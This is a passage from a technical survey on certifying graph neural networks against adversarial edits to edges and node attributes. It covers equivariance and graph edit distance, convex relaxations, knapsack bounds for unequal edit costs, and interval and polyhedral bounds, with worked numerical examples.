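| delete {2,3} | 4.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| delete {3,4} | 3.966 | 0.908 | 1.150 |
| insert {1,3} | 3.945 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| insert {2,4} | 3.945 | 0.854 | 1.181 |
| insert {1,4} | 4.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The smallest total is 3.945, so "chain" is certified at budget 1. At budget 2 the attacker can reach the star, whose total of 3.871 changes the class to "hub", so the true radius is 1.

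Inserting the edge {1,3} and renaming the nodes as before, so that 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 2, 4, 1 and 3, gives a graph with the edges {2,4}, {1,4}, {1,3} and {1,2}. This graph differs from the original path in five of the six node pairs, but its edit distance from the path is 1. The layer's outputs, in order of the new node numbers, are (1.181, 0.955, 0.854, 0.955). They add up to 3.945, as they did before the renaming, and the class is still "chain".

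In the table, the output for node 1 of the original path never exceeds 1.000, so its label "end" is certified at budget 1. This node is number 2 in the renamed graph, and entry 2 of the output is 0.955, which still means "end". Entry 1 is 1.181, but it belongs to the old node 3, so it doesn't contradict the certificate. The old node 2 has no certificate, since deleting {1,2} lowers its output to 0.908 and changes its label.

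### What the certificate covers

The seven adjacency matrices in the table represent five different graphs up to relabelling. These five have 42 labelled copies among the 64 possible graphs on four labelled nodes. The certificate covers all 42, so the guarantee no longer depends on how the nodes are numbered, though it still covers only five graphs up to relabelling.

The certified radius and certified accuracy keep their numerical values, and only the meaning of the budget changes. Schuchardt and colleagues illustrate this with PointNet, a point-cloud classifier. An existing verifier had certified it against changes with an average size of 0.959 when the points keep their order. Since PointNet ignores the order, the same figure holds for the distance after the best matching of points. Schuchardt and Günnemann had observed in 2022 that if an invariant point-cloud classifier is constant on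 a set of inputs, it is also constant on all their transformed copies, but they had not asked whether a task calls for this.

The argument works for any threat set defined with fixed node labels, and the certificate covers every relabelled copy of the graphs in that set. The certificate gives a full edit-distance guarantee only if the threat set contains all combinations of up to $k$ edits. If the attacker may alter only certain "fragile" node pairs, the certificate does not cover graphs that need other edits, however small their edit distance. Limits on the changes at each node are tied to the node itself, so they move with it under relabelling.

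Checking whether the certificate covers a given graph $B$ still means deciding whether $\mathrm{GED}(A,B)\le k$, which is the problem described in the previous section.

### A ceiling from twin nodes

Equivariance also limits how much anyone can certify. Two nodes are similar if some relabelling turns one into the other and leaves the adjacency matrix and the attributes unchanged. The two ends of a path are similar. Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2024), in *Orbit-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, show that an equivariant model gives similar nodes the same output. If $P$ turns $v$ into $w$, with $PAP^{\top}=A$ and $PX=X$, then

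$$
f(A,X)=f(PAP^{\top},PX)=P\,f(A,X).
$$

Entry $w$ of the right-hand side is the output at $v$, so the two outputs are equal. As *Pard* (2024) stresses, this holds however powerful the network is.

Suppose an equivariant model gives $v$ and $w$ different labels, and $k$ edits produce a graph in which they are similar. The model gives both nodes the same label on the edited graph, so at least one node's label has changed. A sound method therefore cannot certify both nodes at budget $k$, although it may certify one.

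Inserting the edge {1,4} into the path produces a cycle in which all four nodes are similar. An equivariant model must give them all the same label, so it can preserve the label "end" or "inner", but not both. If the original labels are correct, certified accuracy at budget 1 cannot exceed 50%. The node classifier above reaches this limit because nodes 1 and 4 are certified.

In general, $v$ and $w$ become similar once they have the same attributes and the same neighbours, apart from each other. Matching their neighbours takes one edge flip for each other node adjacent to exactly one of them, which is at most the sum of their degrees. Nodes with few edges are therefore the most vulnerable. If the attributes of $v$ and $w$ differ, making them equal takes further changes. An attacker who can change only edges can never make two nodes with different attributes similar, so the ceiling does not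 apply to such pairs.

The ceiling follows from the definition of equivariant robustness, so changing the model does not raise it. Under the identity relabelling, the output at $w$ on the edited graph must equal the original label of $w$. The relabelling that turns $v$ into $w$ leaves the edited graph unchanged, so the same output must also equal the original label of $v$. No model can meet both conditions if the two labels differ. A model that uses node numbers to tell $v$ and $w$ apart can pass a test that keeps the numbering fixed, but swapping the numbers then swaps the labels it predicts.

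### How a model loses equivariance

Step 1 of the proof needs exact equality for every relabelling, and several common additions to graph networks break it. The best known is a unique identifier for each node. Identifiers can help a model tell graphs apart. With the attribute 1 everywhere, the layer above outputs 1 at every node of a six-node cycle and at every node of two separate triangles, so it cannot distinguish these graphs. *Building powerful and equivariant graph neural networks with structural message-passing* (2020) explains that a node can count the messages it receives but cannot tell how many different nodes they come from. Identifiers remove that limit. But identifiers that follow the node order cause the same problem as using the identity matrix as $X$, described in the first section. *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the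 model may predict two different classes for the same graph, at least one of which must be wrong.

*On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the training loss that pushes models with node identifiers towards equivariance, and reports better generalisation and faster training. This is not enough for a certificate, because a nearly equivariant model may still change its prediction under some relabelling of the nodes.

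If the identifiers are instead permuted along with the nodes, the layers stay equivariant, but the edit distance must also count changes to the identifiers. When $X$ is the identity matrix, a matching adds 2 to the distance for every node it pairs with a differently numbered one. Any matching other than the identity moves at least two nodes, so it adds at least 4. For budgets below 4, only the identity matching remains, and the edit-distance guarantee reduces to the fixed-label one.

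Running a model on every assignment of node identifiers and averaging the results makes its output exactly independent of the identifiers, but this takes $n!$ runs for a graph with $n$ nodes. *On the Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs* (2021) describes a design that needs only $n$ runs. Each run marks one node with a 1 and all the others with 0, and the network averages the outputs. Relabelling the graph changes only the order of the runs, which does not affect the average.

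Random node attributes are a milder case. A single run gives different answers for a graph and its relabelled copy, but if every node draws its numbers independently from the same distribution, the distribution of answers is equivariant. *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (2026) notes that such models are equivariant in expectation. The proof therefore applies when the model's output is defined as the expected value, but not when it is a single draw. If a program fixes the random seed and draws the numbers in node order, each node's numbers depend on its position in that order, so they act as identifiers again.

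Some layers use the node order directly, for example by keeping only the first ten neighbours of each node, and sometimes this is deliberate. In drug design, replacing two of the three similar fluorine atoms in fluroxene with chlorine and bromine raises a measure of its solubility in fats from 1.7 to 2.4. An equivariant model cannot output this replacement because it must treat the three atoms alike. One of Morris and colleagues' architectures therefore picks atoms from a group of similar ones in ascending order of index. They also define a weaker property, orbit-equivariance, under which relabelling may change which of the similar nodes gets which output but not the collection of outputs. The proposition does not cover models with only this weaker property, because its proof uses the output at each node.

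Positional encodings break equivariance in a less obvious way. They describe a node's place in the graph, often using eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian (the degree matrix minus the adjacency matrix). If $u$ is an eigenvector, so is $-u$, and the software has to choose one. For the four-node path, one eigenvector is about $u = (0.653, 0.271, -0.271, -0.653)$. Reversing the node numbering leaves the adjacency matrix unchanged, so the software returns $u$ again, but equivariance requires the reversed vector, which is $-u$. No rule that chooses the sign from the matrix alone can fix this.

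*Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (Lim, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) introduces two networks whose outputs don't depend on the choice of eigenvectors. SignNet gives the same result for an eigenvector $u$ and its negative $-u$. BasisNet handles repeated eigenvalues, which have infinitely many valid sets of eigenvectors. These networks restore the symmetry, but they don't provide the fixed-label certificate, which would have to account for how each edge edit changes the eigenvectors.

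Procedures wrapped around an equivariant model must also preserve equivariance. Randomized smoothing does this if its noise and its vote respect relabelling, but voting schemes that group edges by node identifiers do not.

### Adding and removing nodes

So far every graph in the threat set has had the same number of nodes. *Universal Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2019) uses a distance that is infinite between graphs of different sizes, and a certificate against edge flips in effect also excludes such pairs. Padding makes graphs of different sizes comparable. *Graph Edit Distance with General Costs Using Neural Set Divergence* (2024), for example, adds isolated nodes to both graphs until they have the same number of nodes, and has separate costs for node and edge edits.

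A certificate at budget $k$ needs only $k$ empty slots, since the attacker can insert at most $k$ nodes. Each slot needs a flag that is 1 if the node is present and 0 if it is absent, to distinguish an isolated node from an absent one. Inserting a node means switching its flag on. Turning a four-node path into a five-node path takes two edits, one for the flag and one for the new edge. Deleting a node with three edges takes four edits, because its edges must be deleted too. The threat set must exclude matrices in which an edge touches an absent node.

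The model has to ignore absent nodes and be equivariant on the padded graph, where relabelling may also move the empty slots. Absent nodes can easily affect the output. In the layer above, a node with attribute 1 and no neighbours outputs 1, so an empty slot with that attribute would raise the path's total from 3.966 to 4.966. A mean readout has to divide by the number of nodes present, not the number of slots. The proposition then holds as before, provided the fixed-label method bounds the effect of the flags as well as the edges. Padding also enlarges the search. With 20 nodes and a budget of 3, the 23 slots give 253 node pairs instead of 190.

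An edge-only certificate does not cover an attacker who adds fake accounts to a social network without changing any link between existing users. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this threat with a certificate for many target nodes at once. With injected nodes equal to 5% of the Citeseer citation network, it certified 81.2% of nodes, compared with 0.0% for node-by-node certificates.

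If every edit counts equally, adding a fake account with 50 links uses 51 units of the edit budget. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which deals with tampering before training, has a variant that limits the number of altered nodes but lets each of them bring any number of edges. This limit may be closer to what an attacker with a few accounts can do.

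### When node identity is known

In some tasks the node numbering is not arbitrary. Huang, Levie and Villar (2023), in *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks*, give the examples of a social network observed over time, where each node is always the same user, and human skeletons, where each node is always the same joint. They distinguish passive symmetries, which change only how we write an object down, from active ones, which may change the object itself. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (2023) traces passive symmetries to arbitrary choices in how the data is represented. Relabelling a molecule's atoms is passive, while swapping the data for a skeleton's left and right joints is active because it turns a left-handed person into a right-handed one.

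If the joints have no attribute that distinguishes left from right, these two people have the same graph up to relabelling. The edit distance between their graphs is 0, and an invariant classifier has to put them in the same class. Such a classifier is a poor model for a task that depends on handedness, even if its certificates are valid. Similarly, if two users exchange all their contacts, the network stays the same up to relabelling, but a fraud detector should probably detect the exchange.

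For such tasks, the right guarantee is a fixed-label certificate measured in edge-flip distance. The prediction isn't expected to stay the same when the nodes are renumbered, so the model may use identifiers and the twin-node ceiling no longer applies. Full equivariance can also reduce accuracy. In experiments on image inpainting, traffic prediction and human pose estimation, Huang and colleagues found that models generalised best with a set of symmetries larger than the graph's own but smaller than the set of all permutations.

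In the definition of Schuchardt and colleagues, $P$ may range over any group of permutations that fits the task. In a computer network with named servers and interchangeable laptops, for example, $P$ would permute only the laptops. The action-induced distance then lies between GED and edge-flip distance, and the proposition holds for any model that is equivariant to those permutations. In practice, one can give each server its own attribute and forbid attribute edits, which rules out any matching between different servers.

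## Convex relaxation for attribute edits, and edits with unequal costs

An equivariant model needs only a certificate at fixed node labels. Zügner and Günnemann designed the first such certificate for graph convolutional networks, which covers edits to binary node attributes. In a citation network, an attribute edit adds a word to a paper's description or removes one. The edges stay fixed, so the guarantee holds for an edit distance in which changing an edge has infinite cost.

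### The worst-case margin under two budgets

Node $t$ has predicted class $c$. An attacker turns the attribute matrix $X$ into $\tilde X$ by flipping entries between 0 and 1, with at most $Q$ flips in total and at most $q$ at any one node. The goal is to find, for each rival class $y$, the minimum of $s_c(\tilde X)-s_y(\tilde X)$ within these budgets.

In a network with one hidden layer, the scores at $t$ depend only on nodes within two steps, so the method discards the rest of the graph.

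The minimum is hard to find because flips are all-or-nothing. The ReLUs also make the margin a non-convex function of the attributes, so a local search can stop at a point that is not the minimum. Zügner and Günnemann relax both the flips and the ReLUs, which gives a linear program whose minimum is never above the true one.

### Bounds on a unit's input

The relaxation needs to know how far the edits can push the input of each ReLU. For hidden unit $j$ at node $m$, that input is

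$$
z_{mj}=\sum_n \hat A_{mn}\sum_d \tilde X_{nd}W_{dj}+b_j,\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}.
$$

The input is linear in the attributes, so each flip changes it by a fixed amount. Turning on attribute $d$ at node $n$ adds $\hat A_{mn}W_{dj}$, and turning it off subtracts the same number. To find the largest possible input, the method takes the $q$ largest increases available at $m$ and at each of its neighbours, then adds up the $Q$ largest of these. It finds the smallest possible input in the same way, using the largest decreases. These bounds are exact for a single unit, because a permitted set of flips reaches each of them.

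Suppose a unit's input is 1 on the unedited graph, $Q=2$ and $q=1$. Flips at one neighbour can raise the input by 2 or 1.5, and flips at another can raise it by 1 or 0.5. With one flip per node, an attacker can add at most $2+1=3$, so the upper bound is $S=4$. Without the per-node budget, the upper bound would be 4.5. If the largest decreases at the two neighbours are 1.8 and 1.2, the lower bound is $R=-2$.

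In deeper layers the method uses interval arithmetic. For an upper bound, it sets each incoming value to its maximum where the weight is positive and to its minimum where the weight is negative. These bounds are looser because there may be no single set of flips that produces all those values.

### The linear envelope of a ReLU

The relaxed problem treats the output $h$ of each ReLU as a variable of its own. If the input $z$ can be negative or positive, so that $R<0<S$, three linear constraints replace the equation $h=\max(z,0)$:

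$$
h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{S\,(z-R)}{S-R}.
$$

The convex relaxation confines $(z,h)$ to a triangle. The two lower sides follow the ReLU, and the upper side joins the ReLU's values at $z=R$ and $z=S$. With $R=-2$ and $S=4$, the upper side gives the constraint $h\le\tfrac23(z+2)$.

| Input $z$ | True output | Largest output in the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
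| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The gap is widest at $z=0$ and is zero at both ends. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no relaxation, since its output is either always $z$ or always 0.

Larger budgets widen the ranges, so more ReLU inputs can change sign and the envelopes grow. The number of such inputs also affects other kinds of verifiers. On a power-flow task, the method in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* verified 54.5% of nodes when each real-valued attribute could change by 0.02, 2.2% at 0.05 and none at 0.1. Verification took 5.1 seconds at 0.01 and 72.7 seconds at 0.1, because many more ReLUs had inputs of uncertain sign.

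### Lower bounds from the dual

Every minimisation linear program has a dual, a maximisation problem whose feasible points all have values at or below the original problem's minimum. Any feasible point of the dual therefore gives a lower bound on the margin, even if neither problem is solved to optimality.

A small example shows what the dual variables do. Let the margin over a rival class be

$$
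2.5+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z),
$$

where $z$ is the input from the example above and lies between −2 and 4. On the unedited graph $z=1$ and the margin is 1.5, which is also its minimum over the whole range.

To bound the margin from below with a linear function, we put a line in place of each ReLU. The term $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ lowers the margin, so it gets the upper side of the envelope and becomes $-\tfrac23(z+2)$. The other term raises the margin, so it needs a line that stays below the ReLU. Any line $\Omega(z-1)$ with a slope $\Omega$ between 0 and 1 will do. The margin is then at least

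$$
2.5+2\Omega(z-1)-\tfrac23(z+2),
$$

and the smallest value of this expression is at $z=-2$ or $z=4$.

| Slope $\Omega$ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −3.5 |

All four numbers are valid bounds, but only $\Omega=1/3$ yields a certificate. It is the best possible slope here, so the envelope causes the remaining gap between 0.5 and 1.5.

In the full network, every sign-changing unit that raises the margin has its own slope. Computing the bound resembles a backward pass. It starts with a coefficient of −1 for the predicted class and +1 for the rival, and multiplies by the transposed weights and message-passing matrices. At each ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the unit is always on and by 0 if it is always off. If the sign can change, it multiplies by $S/(S-R)$ where the unit lowers the margin and by $\Omega$ where the unit raises it. At the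 input, each attribute entry has a coefficient $\Phi_{nd}$, and

$$
s_c(\tilde X)-s_y(\tilde X)\;\ge\;\beta-\sum_{n,d}\Phi_{nd}\tilde X_{nd},
$$

where $\beta$ collects the constants.

Flipping an entry lowers this linear bound by $\Phi_{nd}$ if the entry is 0 and by $-\Phi_{nd}$ if it is 1. The gain $\Delta_{nd}$ is this amount, or 0 if the amount is negative. To minimize the bound, the attacker takes the $q$ largest gains at each node and then the $Q$ largest of those. Subtracting their sum from the bound's value on the unedited graph gives the dual objective.

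Zügner and Günnemann prove that relaxing the flips does not change the minimum, and the same reasoning explains why. The linear program lets each entry take any value between 0 and 1 and limits the total change instead of the number of flips. But half a flip brings half the gain and uses half a unit of budget, so whole flips with the largest gains are always among the best choices. The ReLU envelope is therefore the only source of error in the linear program.

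The slopes can be optimised by gradient ascent or set to the default $\Omega=S/(S-R)$. With the default, computing a certificate takes about as much computation as evaluating the network once per class. In the example above, the default is 1/2, which fails, while 1/3 succeeds. On real data, the default was often only slightly worse than optimised slopes. It lowered the average largest certified $Q$ by 0.54 on the citation network Cora-ML and by 0.18 on Citeseer. The drop on PubMed was 2.3, which is considerable given that ordinarily trained models reached 5.82 there with the default.

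The flips that the bound selects also serve as an attack, which Zügner and Günnemann try on the original network with no relaxation.

### Certified shares before and after robust training

The experiments used graph convolutional networks with one hidden layer of 32 units, trained with labels for 10% of the nodes. The per-node budget $q$ was 1% of the number of attributes, which is 37 flips on Citeseer, about 29 on Cora-ML and 5 on PubMed, so at $Q=12$ it has an effect only on PubMed.

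With ordinary training and 12 flips allowed, the method certified 54% of nodes on Cora-ML, 17% on Citeseer and 15% on PubMed. Most of the other nodes lacked a certificate because the model was vulnerable at them. Attacks succeeded on two thirds of all nodes on Citeseer and a quarter on Cora-ML, and the share of nodes neither certified nor successfully attacked never exceeded 30% on any dataset at any budget. On Cora-ML, almost all nodes certified for 50 or more flips had neighbourhoods in which at least 80% of the nodes shared one predicted class.

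The lower bound is differentiable in the network's weights, so training can raise it directly. Zügner and Günnemann add a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$
\sum_{y\ne c}\max\{0,\;M-g_y\},
$$

where $g_y$ is the lower bound on the margin over class $y$. The penalty is 0 once every bound reaches the target $M$. Applying cross-entropy to the bounds themselves would keep rewarding larger worst-case margins and make the model overconfident.

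Unlabelled nodes can also be included, with the currently predicted class as $c$. Because some of those predictions are wrong, unlabelled nodes have a lower target of $M=\ln 1.5\approx0.41$, compared with $\ln 9\approx2.20$ for labelled nodes. With two classes, these targets correspond to worst-case probabilities of 60% and 90%.

The table compares ordinary training with robust training on all nodes at $Q=12$, averaged over five data splits.

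| Dataset | Certified at $Q=12$ | Average largest certified $Q$ | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% → 76% | 6.77 → 18.48 | 67% → 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% → 91% | 16.36 → 35.58 | 83% → 83% |
| PubMed | 15% → 63% | 5.82 → 47.56 | 86% → 86% |

Without the penalty on unlabelled nodes, the certified shares were 54% on Citeseer and 74% on Cora-ML, so the penalty accounts for much of the improvement there. On PubMed it added one percentage point. Training for a larger budget reduced accuracy somewhat. On Citeseer, raising $Q$ from 12 to 48 lowered accuracy from 99% to 87% on labelled nodes and from 68% to 66% on test nodes.

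In the robust Citeseer model, 24% of nodes have no certificate, so Zügner and Günnemann's results don't support their claim that an attack with up to 12 flips "cannot do any harm" to it. The certified nodes also include some with wrong predictions. On Cora-ML, about 85% of predictions are correct and 91% of nodes have certificates, so at least 6% of nodes have a certificate for a wrong prediction.

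### Edits with unequal costs

Counting flips treats every edit as equally easy. An attacker who writes a spam page may find it simple to add harmless words and hard to remove the words that sell the product. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore give insertions and deletions separate costs:

$$
d\big((A,X),(A',X')\big)=c_X^{+}n_X^{+}+c_X^{-}n_X^{-}+c_A^{+}n_A^{+}+c_A^{-}n_A^{-}.
$$

Here $n_X^{+}$ and $n_X^{-}$ are the numbers of inserted and deleted attributes, and $n_A^{+}$ and $n_A^{-}$ are the corresponding numbers for edges. An infinite cost forbids an edit. Minimising this distance over all relabellings gives a graph edit distance with unequal costs. Relabelling never turns an insertion into a deletion, so if the model is equivariant, a fixed-label certificate again covers the whole edit-distance ball.

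Earlier deterministic certificates for graph networks allowed only costs of 1 and infinity. Schuchardt and colleagues extend them to other costs, including those for edge edits. For attribute edits, they keep most of Zügner and Günnemann's derivation but change how the worst flips are selected.

### From the largest gains to a knapsack problem

With equal costs, the worst case consists of the largest gains. With unequal costs, an attacker has to weigh each gain against its price. Let $u_{nd}$ be 1 if the attacker flips entry $(n,d)$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c_{nd}$ be the cost of that flip. For a total budget $B$ and per-node budgets $\rho_n$, the worst case is

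$$
\max_u\sum_{n,d}\Delta_{nd}u_{nd}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{n,d}c_{nd}u_{nd}\le B,\qquad\sum_d c_{nd}u_{nd}\le\rho_n\ \text{for every } n.
$$

This is a knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. It arises twice in a certificate, when bounding the inputs of the first hidden layer and when subtracting the worst flips from the linear bound on the margin.

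Picking the edits with the largest gains first is unsound when costs differ. Suppose the budget is 4, two insertions cost 2 each and have gains of 5 and 4, and three deletions cost 1 each and have gains of 3, 2 and 1. This method picks the two insertions, for a total gain of 9. The best choice is the insertion with gain 5 and the deletions with gains 3 and 2, which also cost 4 in total but gain 10. If the linear bound on the unedited graph is 9.5, subtracting 9 leaves 0.5, so the prediction appears robust. Subtracting the correct total of 10 leaves −0.5, so there is no certificate.

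Dynamic programming finds the exact optimum. Within a node, all insertions have the same cost, and so do all deletions, so the best $i$ insertions and $j$ deletions are those with the largest gains. The algorithm then adds the nodes one by one and records the highest total gain for each total cost.

As an example with per-node budgets, suppose each node has a budget of 2. Node $a$ has the insertion worth 5 and the deletions worth 3 and 1, and node $b$ has the insertion worth 4 and the deletion worth 2. The earlier optimum would spend 3 at node $a$, which exceeds its budget.

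| Amount spent | Best gain at $a$ | Best gain at $b$ | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | not allowed | not allowed | 7 |
| 4 | not allowed | not allowed | 9 |

Each entry in the last column is the best total from splitting that amount between the two nodes. For an amount of 3, using 2 at $a$ and 1 at $b$ gives $5+2=7$. With the whole budget of 4, the best total is now 9.

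The running time grows linearly with the number of nodes, but for each node it also grows with

$$
\frac{B}{c^{+}}\cdot\frac{B}{c^{-}}\cdot\frac{\rho}{c^{+}}\cdot\frac{\rho}{c^{-}},
$$

where $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$ are the two costs and $\rho$ is the largest per-node budget. With unit costs, $B=25$ and $\rho=37$, this product is about 860,000. The certificate needs many such solutions, since every hidden unit has its own upper and lower bound.

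A faster option is to allow fractional flips. The attacker ranks the flips at each node by gain per unit of cost and takes them in that order until the node's budget runs out, using a fraction of the last one if necessary. The attacker then ranks all the selected flips together and spends the total budget in the same way. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that this procedure solves the relaxed problem exactly.

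At node $a$, the deletion worth 3 has the best ratio. The second unit of budget covers half of the insertion worth 5, so the node's total is 5.5. Node $b$ contributes 4, which makes the relaxed optimum 9.5, compared with the true optimum of 9. Overestimating the attacker only lowers the bound on the margin, so the certificate stays sound. It becomes slightly weaker because, with unequal costs, the relaxed optimum may require a fractional flip. The dual of Zügner and Günnemann's linear program leads to this relaxed knapsack when the costs differ, and Schuchardt and colleagues used the relaxation in their experiments on attribute edits.

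The exact algorithm assumes only two different costs, so it handles attribute edits or edge edits but not both together, but the exact verifier of Liu and colleagues allows both in one threat set.

### Insertion and deletion costs on Cora-ML

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the weighted certificate on ordinarily trained graph convolutional networks with two layers and 32 hidden units. They trained on 20 nodes per class, used five random seeds, and again set the per-node budgets to 1% of the number of attributes. Their version of Cora-ML has 2,708 papers and 1,433 attributes, while Zügner and Günnemann's has 2,995 papers and 2,879 attributes, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

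Raising the cost of any edit removes graphs from the threat set, so certified accuracy at a given distance cannot fall. The size of the increase shows how much that type of edit contributed to the worst case. On Cora-ML, raising the cost of insertions increased certified accuracy much more than raising the cost of deletions. The result on Citeseer was similar. At edit distance 25, with deletions at cost 1, certified accuracy was 6.6% when insertions cost 1 and 23.4% when they cost 4. Raising the deletion cost had no noticeable effect there.

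Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that the models are less robust to insertions than to deletions, which agrees with earlier findings from attacks. This may be partly because a paper uses only a small share of the vocabulary, so an attacker has far more words to add than to remove.

These differences are visible only if the bound is tight enough. In the same experiment with interval arithmetic through the whole network, which uses no envelope or dual, raising either cost alone had no noticeable effect. That method certified distances of at most 10 on Cora-ML, compared with more than 50 for the convex relaxation. But interval arithmetic was faster, taking 1.2 minutes to train a model and certify it at 100 budgets, compared with 9.7 minutes for the convex relaxation.

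### Converting a uniform radius

Any existing certificate for equal costs can also be extended to unequal costs without solving a knapsack problem. If a prediction is certified for any $r$ edits and the lowest edit cost is $c_{\min}$, then a budget of $r\,c_{\min}$ allows at most $r$ edits, so the prediction is certified up to a weighted distance of $r\,c_{\min}$. This method assumes that the attacker can make the most damaging edits at the lowest cost.

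In the five-edit example without per-node budgets, suppose the linear bound is 12 on the unedited graph and its slopes stay fixed. Two edits can lower the bound by at most $5+4=9$, but three can lower it by 12, which leaves no positive margin, so the uniform radius is 2. Since the cheapest edit costs 1, the converted radius is also 2. The knapsack optimum is 10 at budget 4 and 12 at budget 5, so solving the knapsack problem certifies a radius of 4.

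On Citeseer, raising the insertion cost from 1 to 4 leaves the lowest edit cost at 1, so the converted certified accuracy at distance 25 would have stayed at 6.6% instead of rising to 23.4%. The uniform certificate has to allow for 25 insertions, although a budget of 25 now permits only six.

If only one type of edit has a finite cost, the conversion loses nothing, because multiplying that cost by a factor is equivalent to dividing all budgets by the same factor. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore needed no new derivation for a certificate that covers only edge deletions.

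## Bounds on the model's output when edges are edited

The certificate for attribute edits relies on the edges staying fixed. When they are fixed, flipping an attribute shifts the input of a first-layer unit by a known amount, and every later layer multiplies by a known matrix. An edge edit changes that matrix, which the network uses in every layer.

### Why edge edits are harder to bound

The scores of a two-layer graph convolutional network are

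$$
\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A XW_1)\,W_2 .
$$

The attributes $X$ appear once, and the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat A$ appears twice. Node $u$'s message in the second layer depends on which of $u$'s edges the attacker has edited, and whether it reaches another node depends on the edge between them. The margin therefore contains products of unknowns and would be quadratic in $\hat A$ even without the ReLU.

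Degree normalisation also allows an edit to change the output of a node that keeps all its edges. In the four-node path with the attribute 1 at every node, deleting the edge {1,2} raises the output of node 3 from 1.075 to 1.150, although node 3 keeps both edges. The deletion lowers the degree of node 2, which raises the weight of its message to node 3 from $1/3$ to $1/\sqrt6\approx0.408$. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, point out that this widens the region a verifier must examine. With two layers of plain message passing, the output depends only on nodes within two steps of the target, but with two graph convolutional layers, deleting an edge three steps away can also matter because it can change the degree of a node two steps away.

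Insertions enlarge the problem further, because an inserted edge can bring any node into the target's neighbourhood. Cora has 5,429 directed edges but more than 7.3 million ordered pairs of nodes. Deletions can only shrink the neighbourhood, so much of the work on node classification allows only deletions.

### Interval and polyhedral bounds

Interval arithmetic carries lower and upper bounds through the model layer by layer. It can handle edge edits, attribute edits or both, and it works for node and graph classification.

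A simple rule for bounding a sum over neighbours adds up the neighbours' ranges, first extending a range to include 0 if that neighbour's edge may or may not be present. This rule ignores the edit budget, so it in effect lets the attacker delete every uncertain edge at once. Hojny and colleagues instead start from the original neighbours and apply only the most damaging edits that the budget allows. Liu and colleagues extend this method to maximum and mean aggregation.

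In their example, a node has three neighbours. The edge to the first, whose value is in [0, 1], is fixed. The attacker may delete the edges to the other two, with values in [2, 3] and [3, 5], or add edges to two more nodes, with values in [−3, 4] and [−2, 2]. The budget is one edit. The table also includes the sum, calculated with the rule of Hojny and colleagues.

| Aggregation | Bounds without the budget | Bounds for at most one edit |
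|---|---|---|
| Sum | [−5, 15] | [2, 13] |
| Maximum | [−3, 5] | [2, 5] |
| Mean | [−1.67, 3.33] | [0.5, 3.25] |

The mean is harder to bound because an edit also changes the number of neighbours. For each split of the attacker's budget into deletions and insertions, the denominator is fixed, and the method picks the most extreme neighbours. It then takes the worst result over all splits.

These bounds are the tightest possible for a single number, but they can be loose for the margin, which compares two. Suppose a node has three neighbours that contribute (4, 3), (2, 1) and (1, 1) to the scores of classes 1 and 2, and the attacker may delete one edge.

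| Deleted neighbour | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The worst margin is 1, so the prediction is robust. But bounding the scores separately gives the intervals [3, 7] and [2, 5], which only guarantee a margin of at least $3-5=-2$. No attack can reach that margin, because the attacker would have to delete the first neighbour for one score and keep it for the other.

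In this layer, the problem is easy to avoid by subtracting the scores before summing. The contributions to the margin are then 1, 1 and 0, and deleting one of the largest leaves an exact bound of 1. Lu and colleagues' verifier, RobLight, uses the same idea for sum and mean aggregation, but it does not work for max aggregation. RobLight multiplies each neighbour's vector by the weight matrix before aggregating, so that one choice of edges applies to all the entries of that vector.

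Polyhedral bounds preserve such dependencies by bounding each number with linear expressions instead of two constants. Let each of $e_1,e_2,e_3$ be 1 if its edge remains and 0 if it is deleted. The scores are $4e_1+2e_2+e_3$ and $3e_1+e_2+e_3$, and their difference is $e_1+e_2$, which is at least 1 after one deletion. In a second layer, however, each message is an edge variable times a hidden value that depends on other edge variables, so the expression is not linear. Hojny and colleagues say this is why the standard linear-bound methods for ordinary networks are difficult to apply to edge edits.

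The difficulty disappears when edges are fixed, and two methods cover edits to binary attributes but not to edges. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024) uses polyhedral bounds for node classification. It combines a sound certifier with a complete one, so the true share of robust nodes lies between the two results. *Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues) uses faster interval bounds. Its intervals start at the first layer's output, because an interval from 0 to 1 at every input would allow all possible attribute vectors.

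Intervals cover edge edits in deep networks, but they widen quickly. In the three-layer networks that Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska tested, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds grew as follows when the attacker could delete one edge.

| Layer | Cora, sum | Cora, mean | Yelp, sum | Yelp, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
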